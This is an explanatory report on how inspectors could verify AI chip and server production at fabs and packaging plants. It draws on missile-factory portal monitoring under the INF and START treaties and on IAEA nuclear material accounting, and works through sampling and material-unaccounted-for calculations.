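# Monitoring Factories to Verify How Many AI Chips and Servers Are Made

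## What would be counted, and why at the factory

Production monitoring is a branch of arms-control verification in which outsiders watch the factories that make a controlled item to check how many the owner has made. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at missile plants, and international inspectors use related methods on nuclear material. Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers has suggested doing the same for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. This would involve some mix of resident inspectors, cameras over key machines, seals on containers and instruments that count items as they pass.

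No state has agreed to let another state or an international body count its AI chips or servers at the factory. The idea is based on proposals, industry data and export control practice.

The count matters because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of these chips. An agreement that limits training, or the chips themselves, requires a figure for how many chips each party has. Each party would submit a declaration of its sites, stocks and output, and the verifier would check whether the party had made more AI chips than it declared. A declaration can give a wrong number for a listed factory, or it can omit a site, machine or shift, whose output is then called undeclared production. Cameras inside a listed factory help a lot in detecting wrong numbers, but they hardly help in finding a factory that was left off the list.

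### From a design file to a server

Making an AI chip takes more than one factory. Production starts with a design, and most designs come from Nvidia, a "fabless" company, meaning one that owns no chip factory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts one firm's share of the market for AI accelerators, or AI chips, at 86%. A design is a file, so inspectors have nothing to count yet, but an inspector who has never seen the design will struggle to recognise the product later.

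The design then becomes a mask set, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print the circuit. Each layer of the chip needs at least one mask. The leading chip factories make many of their advanced masks themselves. One set can print many wafers, so masks indicate what a factory can make but reveal very little about how much it makes.

The next step is wafer processing. A factory, or fab, builds up the circuits of many chips layer by layer on a silicon disc, usually 300 mm across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest layers.

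At wafer test, the fab or a contractor touches probes to each chip on the wafer and records which ones work. The share that works is called the yield. This test produces the first record of how many good chips were made. A saw then cuts the wafer into dozens of small, separate rectangles called dies, so there are now many objects to trace instead of one.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from a separate supply chain. HBM consists of stacked memory dies and is mounted right beside the logic die. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one working unit, usually with a TSMC technology called CoWoS. That unit is the first product in the process that would count as an AI chip under an agreement.

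After a final test of the finished package, contractors mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for this kind of work. The annual report also lists TSMC and Samsung as foundries (fabs that make other firms' designs) and all three memory makers as suppliers.

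Economists measure market concentration with an index that squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* puts HBM at 4,174, with the top firm holding about 57%. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is the square of TSMC's 90% share. EUV machines score close to 10,000. These scores suggest that packaging plants are at least as good a place to monitor production as fabs.

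How many fabs an inspectorate would have to cover depends on which chips it wants to track. Scher and colleagues thought that two or three plants supported the five-nanometre process behind most AI chips of 2025. (The "nanometre" label names a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller means newer.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives fewer than 20 facilities for cutting-edge AI chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts fewer than two dozen worldwide that could work at 14 nanometres or below. These figures are compatible because they cover different ranges of chips. A party that accepts slower chips that use more power can make them at older plants, so a careful verifier has to monitor those plants too.

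The concentration figures describe a world market centred on Taiwan and South Korea, but the states most likely to want the check are the United States and China. The relevant supply chain for Chinese output is China's own, which Scher and colleagues call emerging but already the source of some notable AI chips. Assessments of its progress differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one that puts China generations behind in EUV lithography and another that finds its recent chips close to parity with recent Western designs. A verifier in Washington therefore can't infer much from TSMC's 90% market share about how many plants it would need to watch in China.

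### Three different claims

"Monitoring production" can mean three things, and they ask for different equipment.

The simplest claim to verify is that a factory's declared count is correct. To test it, the monitor needs a count of the same objects over the same period from a source the factory doesn't control. Both sides have to agree on the unit (wafers, dies or finished packages), how to treat scrap, and where on the production line to count. If a plant makes a million chips a year and the monitor's count may be off by 1%, 10,000 chips a year could go undeclared without the monitor detecting it.

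A production cap requires less evidence, at least in theory, because the monitor only has to show that output stayed under a ceiling. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that an inspector could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or the number of lithography machines inside. If the machinery couldn't make more than the cap allows, nobody has to count wafers. But the same processes also make smartphone chips, so a maximum based on machinery covers everything the fab might make. For a mixed fab, that maximum will usually be far above any sensible cap on AI chips, and the inspector will still have to find out which chips the fab actually made.

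A cap of zero is the exception. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades interventions by technical readiness. It rates verifying that a fab has shut down, which satellite images and electricity use can show, as "high", and inspections that check a maximum number of chips or an approved design as only "medium". These grades are the paper's own preliminary estimates, but the ordering makes sense because an idle fab is easier to recognise than a busy one that is obeying a quota.

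The most demanding claim to verify is that every new chip enters a register. A correct total is not enough for this, because the total stays the same if someone swaps a working chip for a dead one. The monitor needs a unique number or physical mark for each chip, and a record of who held the chip at every hand-over until it reaches a known data centre.

A register also can't be used to check its own completeness. An inspector who visits data centres and checks every serial number on the list can find every listed chip in place and still learn nothing about unlisted chips. The register's total has to be compared with an independent count, and the factory is the obvious place to make one.

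*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, six include some tracking of production, and two include production caps. Most of the proposals therefore call for information that factory monitoring would provide, but only three include inspections of fabs.

### Why start at the factory

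The main alternative is to look for the data centres where the chips end up. Finding them is harder than their large size and high power use suggest.

Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on spotting large data centres, because developers can distribute training across several sites that work on one model together. A job that needs 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip, often used as a unit of comparison) could run as 20 sites of 5,000. Even if splitting the job made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat would pay. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and around 500 data centres in the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable only down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, so it could miss a 5,000-chip site.

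Data centres are also a poor proxy for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart note that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to non-AI work, and some of the larger sites run classified government networks that no host will want to open to inspectors. Inspectors who did get in would still have to look for AI chips. By contrast, there are fewer than 20 fabs to monitor. Scher and Thiergart still want both kinds of monitoring, though they think monitoring data centres may be enough in less adversarial settings, such as domestic regulation.

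The case for counting chips at the factory grows stronger over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold a year. As it falls, smaller hidden sites become worth finding, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part of any agreement that fails first. In their analysis, tracking new chips from the factory does not fail this way, because every chip is tracked the same way however few would be enough for a violation. They add that if no new chip can escape tracking, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

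Counting chips at the factory would miss those that left before monitoring began, and hundreds of thousands to millions of existing chips have no publicly known owner. Monitors would also still have to make sure there are no hidden fabs. For now, that should be easier than searching for hidden server halls, because fabs are much larger and more unusual.

It is fair to worry about how long chip manufacturing will stay concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns against building a governance system that depends on this concentration but cannot preserve it. *The Closing Window* (2026) responds to the same worry by proposing that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept verification later. Such a rule would help keep the count reliable, but it would also protect the lead of whoever already has the equipment, and a state denied it may not see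 the rule as arms control at all.

### The proposals so far

Shavit, then at Harvard, gave the idea its first full outline. He proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by inspecting a random sample of chips, each of which would log its own activity. Because inspectors would check only a sample, he estimated that a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectorate could cover a world stock of 10 million chips. This would take about 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors if each did 1,000. But the sample has to be drawn from a full list of chips, which would first have to be compiled.

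Shavit proposed that a consortium of governments monitor the production lines of high-end fabs, perhaps with continuous video of key machines, which he thought would be "relatively straightforward". He drew on work by Mauricio Baker, who has since proposed a layered scheme for monitoring fabs. Wafers would then move through dicing and packaging under a chain of custody, with the most recent holder responsible for anything missing, until each chip's identifier was listed in a directory with its owner's name. Shavit worried about the stages after the fab because those facilities are less concentrated. That is true of packaging in general, but far fewer companies do the advanced packaging that AI chips need, so the gap may be smaller than he feared.

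Wasil and colleagues listed fab inspection as one of ten verification methods. Besides the bounds from floor area and machine counts, they proposed examining sample chips partway through production to check for any control features an agreement requires. They also proposed keeping inspectors on site permanently if periodic visits are not enough. They identified concealing manufacturing capacity as the way to evade these inspections.

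Scher and Thiergart gave factories a more central role. They proposed registering key production facilities, inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs, following new chips to their data centres, and tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines so that a covert fab would lack tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly includes production quotas, a chip registry and a chain of custody in its "Compute Pause Button".

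Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to treaty language. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe. Under the agreement, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes AI chips or might be making them. Monitoring would cover fabrication, HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. The accompanying notes also suggest tracking EUV machines, which are an input to chip production.

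Under the second paragraph of the article, production of AI chips halts where tracking and monitoring are not feasible or not yet in place, and it resumes only when the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. This gives a plant's owner a strong reason to let the monitors in quickly, because the plant stands idle until then, whereas most inspection regimes let a plant run unless inspectors find something wrong.

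Under the agreement, sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking machines need a consensus of the executive council, because a machine keeps producing for years after its owner leaves the agreement. Sales of chips or machines to non-parties have a presumption of denial. The council may also cap annual output so that no party can stockpile chips, leave, and get ahead before the others can react. The drafters call this "breakout".

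The article doesn't specify a monitoring method. It leaves the definitions of "AI chip" and "production facility", the list of monitored activities and the monitoring techniques to an annex that nobody has written. The commentary also seems inconsistent about how easily inspectors could identify an AI chip. One passage says that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to discern from its outward characteristics, and another says that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic units. Both can be true if the inspector in the second passage can look inside the package or read the design and the inspector in the first can't. Identification would then depend on whether inspectors have the right to look inside, which the article leaves open.

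If monitoring proved unworkable, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. Even a ban would require someone at the fabs to confirm that they make only other kinds of chips.

The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors and the later texts build on the earlier ones. Scher is an author of three of the works discussed here, Barnett of three, and Koopmanschap of two. None of the proposals reports a trial in a working fab. The proposal that contains Article VI also says that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

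### How good the count has to be

No inspector catches every violation, so designers of verification systems argue about three quantities. Detection probability is the chance that the monitor notices a violation if there is one. Timeliness is the delay between the violation and the alarm. The third is the smallest amount of cheating the parties have decided is worth detecting, which largely determines how much it costs to achieve a given detection probability and timeliness.

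Suppose a packaging plant ships a million packages a year, all declared to be ordinary processors, but 10,000 of them (1%) are really AI chips. Each is as fast as an H100, and together they are about enough to fill a 10-megawatt data centre. The monitor picks packages at random and examines them with a method that never makes mistakes. The chance of finding at least one AI chip in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 90% at about 230 checks, a light burden for a plant of this size. If the monitor needs to detect as few as 1,000 AI chips, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 checks.

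Timeliness is a more demanding requirement. Shavit asked for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a cheater has gained any meaningful advantage. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and they estimate that a run of that size would take 16 H100s two years. If the work divides perfectly, 10,000 H100s would need little more than a day. An alarm that comes after the chips are running is therefore too late for that rule, so the monitor has only the time it takes to ship and install them. A count at the factory gate uses up less of that time than any later check.

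The draft also makes very small quantities worth detecting, because it forbids any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100 in computing speed. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of 16 AI chips among the million packages, the monitor would have to examine more than 130,000 packages, over one in eight. Random checks save much less work at that rate, so it makes more sense to give every AI chip an identity at the factory and track each one when it leaves.

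## Watching the gates of missile factories

From July 1988 to December 2009, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and checked what came out of it. For about 13 of those years, Soviet and later Russian inspectors could carry out the same checks at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Arms-control specialists call this portal monitoring. Inspectors continuously watch a factory's fence and gates and may check what leaves, but they may not go inside.

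The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, created both posts. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the production of new ones. Before then, neither country had let outsiders watch one of its weapons plants around the clock. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the US side, described the monitoring in an official history from the early 1990s, now online as *On Site Inspections INF Treaty* (2019).

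### Two missiles that looked alike

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, the best known of the banned Soviet missiles. It also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover, and Soviet negotiators said the Soviet Union would keep making it.

The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. A ballistic missile consists of stages, sections with their own motors that drop away in turn, and the first stage of the SS-25 resembled that of the SS-20. Both missiles left the plant inside launch canisters of similar size and weight, which travelled in similar railcars. The canisters hid the clearest differences. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25.

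Satellites were not enough because they did not watch the plants all the time and had trouble distinguishing vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other vehicles, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators. Even a perfect photograph of a railcar would not have shown a 20-centimetre difference in something sealed inside it. Inspectors therefore had to be at the gate, with some way to see into the canister.

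The Soviet negotiators themselves proposed letting American inspectors weigh, measure and take images of railcars at Votkinsk. The treaty also gave the Americans the right, eight times a year, to choose a canister and have it opened so that they could look at the missile inside.

Eight random openings a year were likely to expose large-scale cheating but could easily miss a few disguised missiles. Suppose that 50 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20. The openings would have had a 16% chance of finding it. With five SS-20s among the 50, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 60%, and with 20 it would have been 99%.

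According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty verifiable if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration also wanted to detect violations that made no military difference, because the Soviet Union would otherwise appear to break treaties at will. Meeting that standard at Votkinsk required looking inside every missile canister, which is why the United States considered an X-ray machine so important.

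### What happened at the gate

The treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, and 30 days later each side could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other country. The first Americans reached Votkinsk on July 2, and a Soviet team landed in Utah the same day.

The American compound covered about 2.5 acres and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, next to the rail line and the road. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors. They watched every road vehicle and railcar that left, and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter in case something went out another way. Soviet escorts were present whenever the Americans took measurements. Both sides received an original of each monthly report, so neither could later dispute what the inspectors had written.

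Up to 23 of the 30 residents were contractors from the Hughes Technical Services Company, including engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and cooks. A few military officers and treaty specialists led them. During the first year, the residents installed traffic lights, gates, closed-circuit television and infrared devices that profiled passing vehicles.

The arrangements at Magna show more clearly how a size threshold keeps monitoring manageable. The Hercules Corporation had made motors there for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, until June 1987, and it still made other rocket motors at the site. For the inspections, the company built a nine-foot double fence, two miles long, around 185 acres. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week. Soviet inspectors could watch all of them leave but had no reason to search a van too small to hold a missile stage.

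The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle big enough to contain the first stage of a Pershing II. They then sent it down a specially built portal road to the inspection area, where Soviet inspectors used a tape and a fixed measuring rod to check whether the cargo exceeded the stage's dimensions of 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres.

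The host had to declare large vehicles, but the inspectors did not have to trust its declarations, because they could also see the other exits and would have noticed a large truck leaving by the wrong one.

The treaty included Magna, a former production plant, so that the Soviet Union would also have a plant to watch. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no plant that raised the same problem as Votkinsk. Each country could monitor the other's plant for up to 13 years. After the second year, both would lose this right if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned type, and they would regain it if the Soviet Union started again.

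The resident inspectors at Votkinsk could say nothing about missiles made elsewhere. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who directed the On-Site Inspection Agency, said in 1988 that inspectors came back more confident about the particular site they had visited, but were not free to go anywhere at any time.

### The quarrel over CargoScan

The American X-ray machine was called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, between an X-ray source and a detector, and inspectors used the image to measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage without opening anything. CargoScan was the only routine check that could have distinguished the 2.87-metre stage from the 3.07-metre one in every missile that left the factory.

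It was also the last piece of equipment to arrive. After a year of inspections, the Soviets still had to approve the technical documents and finish the buildings, and the Americans had to ship and test the machine. The US government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until the machine worked.

Questions like these went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that the treaty set up to resolve disputes over compliance and procedure. It began meeting in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on the two gates. The two governments signed the resulting memorandum of agreement on December 21, 1989. It covered the number of exits, the way the host would present missile stages for checking, the procedure for every departing vehicle, the inspectors' patrols and radios, and the requirements for installing CargoScan.

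Two months later the sides were in open dispute anyway. American technicians had installed and tested the X-ray source, and in February 1990 the United States declared the machine ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. According to *On Site Inspections INF Treaty*, they raised questions about the storage of the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they worried a powerful X-ray might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design.

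On March 1 a railcar with a missile inside came through the gate. The inspectors took their usual measurements, and the American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where it stayed under observation for eight days while their governments talked.

The delay made the factory's deliveries late, and its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fined it. Lifflander recalls Soviet staff telling the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asking, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay.

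On March 9 the Soviet side announced that the railcar would leave without a scan. Peterson invoked another right under the treaty and asked to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be a permitted SS-25. Two more missiles left the same day after manual checks, again without a scan and over American objections.

Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister. A delegation from each capital then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept CargoScan within the terms of the memorandum. By the end of March the machine was scanning departing railcars.

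The official history describes the Soviet refusal as a denial of treaty rights and an extremely serious step. Lifflander remembers a calmer affair, in which Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and threw a foam football around with the inspectors, and he says Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Both accounts agree that the monitors were at the gate for almost 21 months before CargoScan, their most important instrument, worked, and that the Soviets could still delay it over tapes and operating procedures after accepting it in principle. During those months, the right to open canisters provided much of the verification that CargoScan was meant to provide. A monitoring plan for chip factories would need a similar fallback, because its instruments would probably arrive late as well.

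### From a banned missile to a running count

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991, kept inspectors at the Votkinsk gate but changed their task. Under the INF Treaty, they had looked for a banned missile. START allowed mobile intercontinental missiles but limited each side to 1,100 warheads on them and 250 such missiles in storage, so the inspectors now had to establish how many missiles there were.

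Mobile missiles worried American planners because they could be hidden on trucks or trains. The Soviet Union might have built extra missiles, hidden them and added them to its forces in a crisis. Satellites had provided only estimates of production, and counting missiles at the factory gate was the most direct way to reduce the uncertainty. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) describes the monitoring post at Votkinsk as some assurance that Russia was not building up a hidden force.

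The routine at the gate changed accordingly. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START, gave monitors the right to confirm the number and type of missiles that the host declared, and that no others left. If a covered object was large enough to be or contain an item limited by the treaty, an escort had to say so at least 30 minutes before the object reached the portal.

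START did not allow X-ray images. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the American inspection work, monitors measured and viewed each canister and recorded each new missile's unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Dropping the X-ray made sense because monitors now only had to count missiles and note their numbers, which didn't require measuring a stage inside a canister.

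The missiles' numbers went into a shared database. When inspectors later arrived at a missile base at short notice, they could compare the numbers on the missiles there with those in the database. A secretly built missile would have no valid number, so Russia could not safely mix it with the declared ones or send it to a declared workshop for repair. Russia also had to give notice when missiles moved between sites and follow set procedures when it destroyed them. American officials called this "cradle-to-grave" monitoring. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide extra missiles, but it made such an effort harder and raised the risk of discovery.

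Reciprocity was again a little artificial, because the United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles in service. To persuade Moscow to accept monitors, it classed its Peacekeeper missile as a mobile type and opened an assembly area at the Thiokol company's plant in Promontory, Utah, to monitoring. Russia's right to set up and run a post at Promontory ended on April 27, 2001, one year after the United States stopped making the Peacekeeper. There is less public information about a third site, at Pavlohrad in Ukraine. The State Department's leaked *Cable 09STATE96009* mentions the accounts for building a monitoring facility there.

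From 2001 onwards, then, the United States watched a Russian factory and Russia watched no American one.

### Why the inspectors left

START expired on December 5, 2009, and the last American inspectors left Votkinsk the day before. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S.* (2009) cited a source close to the talks as saying that Russia insisted on leaving factory monitoring out of the next treaty. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported Russia's complaint that American monitors could check all of Russia's new missiles, while Russia had no monitors in the United States. The complaint was accurate but left out that the United States was no longer producing missiles of this kind, so Russian monitors there would have had nothing to count.

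In Washington the two parties blamed each other. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama's officials felt "stuck" with the Bush administration's decision to leave Votkinsk out of the proposal it sent to Moscow in November 2008. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification under Bush, confirmed the omission. She said the Bush administration had planned to limit only warheads, not missiles, so it did not need to count every missile Russia built. She thought Obama's team should have kept the post because it had agreed to limit both.

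That argument has some merit, because the need for a production count depends on what the treaty limits. But New START, the treaty that followed, weakens it somewhat. New START counted deployed missiles and did not cap mobile missiles in storage, so a newly built missile did not by itself bring Russia closer to a limit. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless thought the United States would have to count or estimate Russia's mobile missiles, both to check the overall limits and to discourage a sudden expansion.

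Critics in Congress feared such an expansion. One Republican aide told The Washington Times that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles once the inspectors had gone, and another said that nobody could count mobile missiles from space. The first fear looked exaggerated at the time, because Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year on average around 2010, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens a year in the 1980s. American inspectors also had 15 years of counts, and any missile hidden before START would by then have been old and probably badly maintained. The Obama administration seems to have cared more about the data that missiles broadcast during test flights, according to the Brookings Institution's *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On*.

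### Notices and serial numbers instead of a gate

New START entered into force in February 2011 and replaced the monitoring post with a notification requirement. Russia and the United States each had to announce, at least 48 hours ahead, that a missile limited by the treaty would leave a production plant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes this more loosely as notice "within 48 hours", which could also mean notice after the missile has left. Only advance notice gives the other side time to point a satellite at the gate.

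The new treaty extended unique identifiers from mobile missiles to every missile and heavy bomber it covered. Each country kept the database up to date with the identifiers of the items at each base, and visiting inspectors could check the items against it. In the first 11 months the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia.

The Congressional Research Service records several objections to this arrangement. Nobody independently counted new missiles any longer. Russia supplied the serial numbers, so the Americans could not be certain that each belonged to only one missile. Russia also no longer had to give notice when it sent mobile missiles out on exercises, and the Americans had lost the right to inspect them on their return, so Russia might have been able to add extra missiles to its force undetected.

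American negotiators answered that inspectors could still confirm the numbers at the bases, and that production was too low to hide much. The second point matters more, because inspecting listed missiles can't reveal unlisted ones, just as checking a register of AI chips can't reveal unregistered chips. In 2011 that gap was tolerable because Russia was making very few missiles and the United States already had a trusted starting count. An AI-chip agreement would start with neither low production nor a trusted count.

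The arrangement also depended on continued cooperation. On January 31, 2023, the State Department said Russia was breaking New START by refusing inspections, and three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Votkinsk has kept working, and by 2011 it was producing two newer intercontinental missiles, the SS-27 and the RS-24. Public information about its output has become weaker in two steps. Until 2009, inspectors counted missiles at the gate. After that, the information came from advance notices and from serial numbers that American inspectors could check at the bases. Since the suspension, it has come mainly from official statements, intelligence and satellite pictures.

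The situation with intermediate-range missiles is similar. The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia then declared a voluntary moratorium on deploying such missiles. Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* points out that nobody had a right to check it, so outsiders had only the word of the Russian authorities and external tools such as satellite imagery. Putin has since said that production of a newer missile, the Oreshnik, is increasing, but inspectors have no post at any factory gate where they could check this.

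### A missile and a box of wafers

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because missiles are large and leave the factory infrequently, through few exits, and because INF inspectors only had to determine whether each one was of a banned type. A chip factory shares some of these conditions, but the object to compare with a missile is a box of finished wafers, which usually holds 25 and is light enough for one person to carry.

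Missiles were easier to monitor than chips would be, mainly because of their size. A missile stage more than three metres long needs a large truck or a railcar, so inspectors at Magna could ignore most of the several hundred vehicles that passed each week. A box of wafers measures less than half a metre along each side and fits on the back seat of a car, and single dies are smaller still. A size threshold low enough to include a box of wafers would also include nearly every vehicle that leaves a fab and many of the bags that staff carry out.

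Missing one item also matters more with chips than with missiles. One undetected SS-20 would hardly have changed the military balance. If each wafer carries 60 large dies, a box of 25 wafers holds 1,500 dies. Under the cluster limit that Scher and colleagues drafted, a single missed box could supply dozens of illegal clusters.

Limiting the number of exits is easier, because the host can modify the site. Hercules fenced its plant and the United States added a portal road within a few months, and a fab owner could likewise send all finished wafers through one door. But the fence around a missile plant only has to stop something the size of a truck. A fence around a fab would have to stop objects small enough to leave with the waste, a returned machine part or an employee, which would mean guarding against smuggling as well as watching traffic.

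For finished chips, the worst mismatch with missile factories is the volume of output. A plant that ships a million packages a year can't present each one for measurement with half an hour's notice. Wafers would be easier to check. At 60 dies per wafer, and ignoring defects, a million dies would fill about 670 boxes a year, or 13 a week. A team the size of the one at Votkinsk could count that many boxes. A fab that also makes phone chips would ship far more, and inspectors would have to check those boxes too. A dispute like the one in March 1990, when the missile factory waited eight days over one railcar, would also do more damage at a fab, because boxes would keep filling up during the delay and customers would soon run short.

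The yes-or-no question is the hardest condition to reproduce. At Votkinsk, inspectors had to decide only whether each missile was an SS-20, which they could do by measuring it, X-raying it or looking under the lid. Under START they had to count missiles, but each one was recognisable and had its own number. With a box of wafers, inspectors would also need to know which design the wafers carry and how many of the dies work. Wafers for AI chips and phone chips have the same diameter and travel in the same boxes, so measuring them from the outside can't tell them apart. An inspector has to examine the circuit pattern or the fab's records of it to identify the design, and needs the test results to learn how many dies work. The inspectors at Votkinsk never had to ask for anything comparable, and they had no right to enter the plant.

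## Accounts, seals and cameras in nuclear and other dual-use plants

In contrast to the monitors at Votkinsk, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go inside nuclear plants and usually leave within days. Between visits, they rely on the plant's own accounts and on seals, cameras and counters left in place.

All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA checks that promise. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare the plant's layout with the declared design and review the surveillance records. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of this system, which also gives inspectors wider rights to look beyond the declared plants. An older version concentrated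 on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's before 1991, so the stronger version's record is weak evidence of how well accounts work on their own.

### Closing the books

Nuclear accounting starts with a boundary. The operator records everything that enters or leaves a defined area, and at intervals, typically once a year, measures everything inside it. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation:

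MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in or the plant produced, Y is what left, and PE is the stock at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is that amount minus the amount the operator finds. A positive MUF is an apparent loss.

Whether MUF should be zero depends on the material. Staff can count fuel assemblies one by one, so any difference points to a bookkeeping mistake or a missing assembly, and someone has to investigate. With powders and solutions, some material sticks in the pipes and every scale and laboratory analysis has an error, so MUF is almost never zero, even when no one has diverted any material. For plants that handle these materials, the IAEA estimates the standard deviation of MUF, written σMUF, by combining the errors in all four terms, then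 tests whether measurement error could explain the difference. If the limits are set at three standard deviations on either side of zero, error alone would push MUF beyond them only about 0.27% of the time.

The IAEA judges how large a loss would matter by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

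Inspectors also have to detect a loss in time. The glossary estimates how long a state with all the necessary facilities ready would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's traditional goals for detecting a sudden loss loosely follow these times: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel, three months for irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The goal for plutonium metal is longer than its conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still detect a loss too late.

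Suppose a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium. It takes in 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 310 kg in stock at the end. According to its records, it should have 350 kg, so MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

The glossary gives 1% as the expected error for a plutonium reprocessing plant. For the 8,000 kg that passed through, σMUF is therefore 80 kg. The missing 40 kg is half a standard deviation, and a plant where no material was diverted would show a difference at least that large, in either direction, in about six years out of ten. A loss would have to exceed 240 kg, or 30 significant quantities, to cross the limit of three standard deviations.

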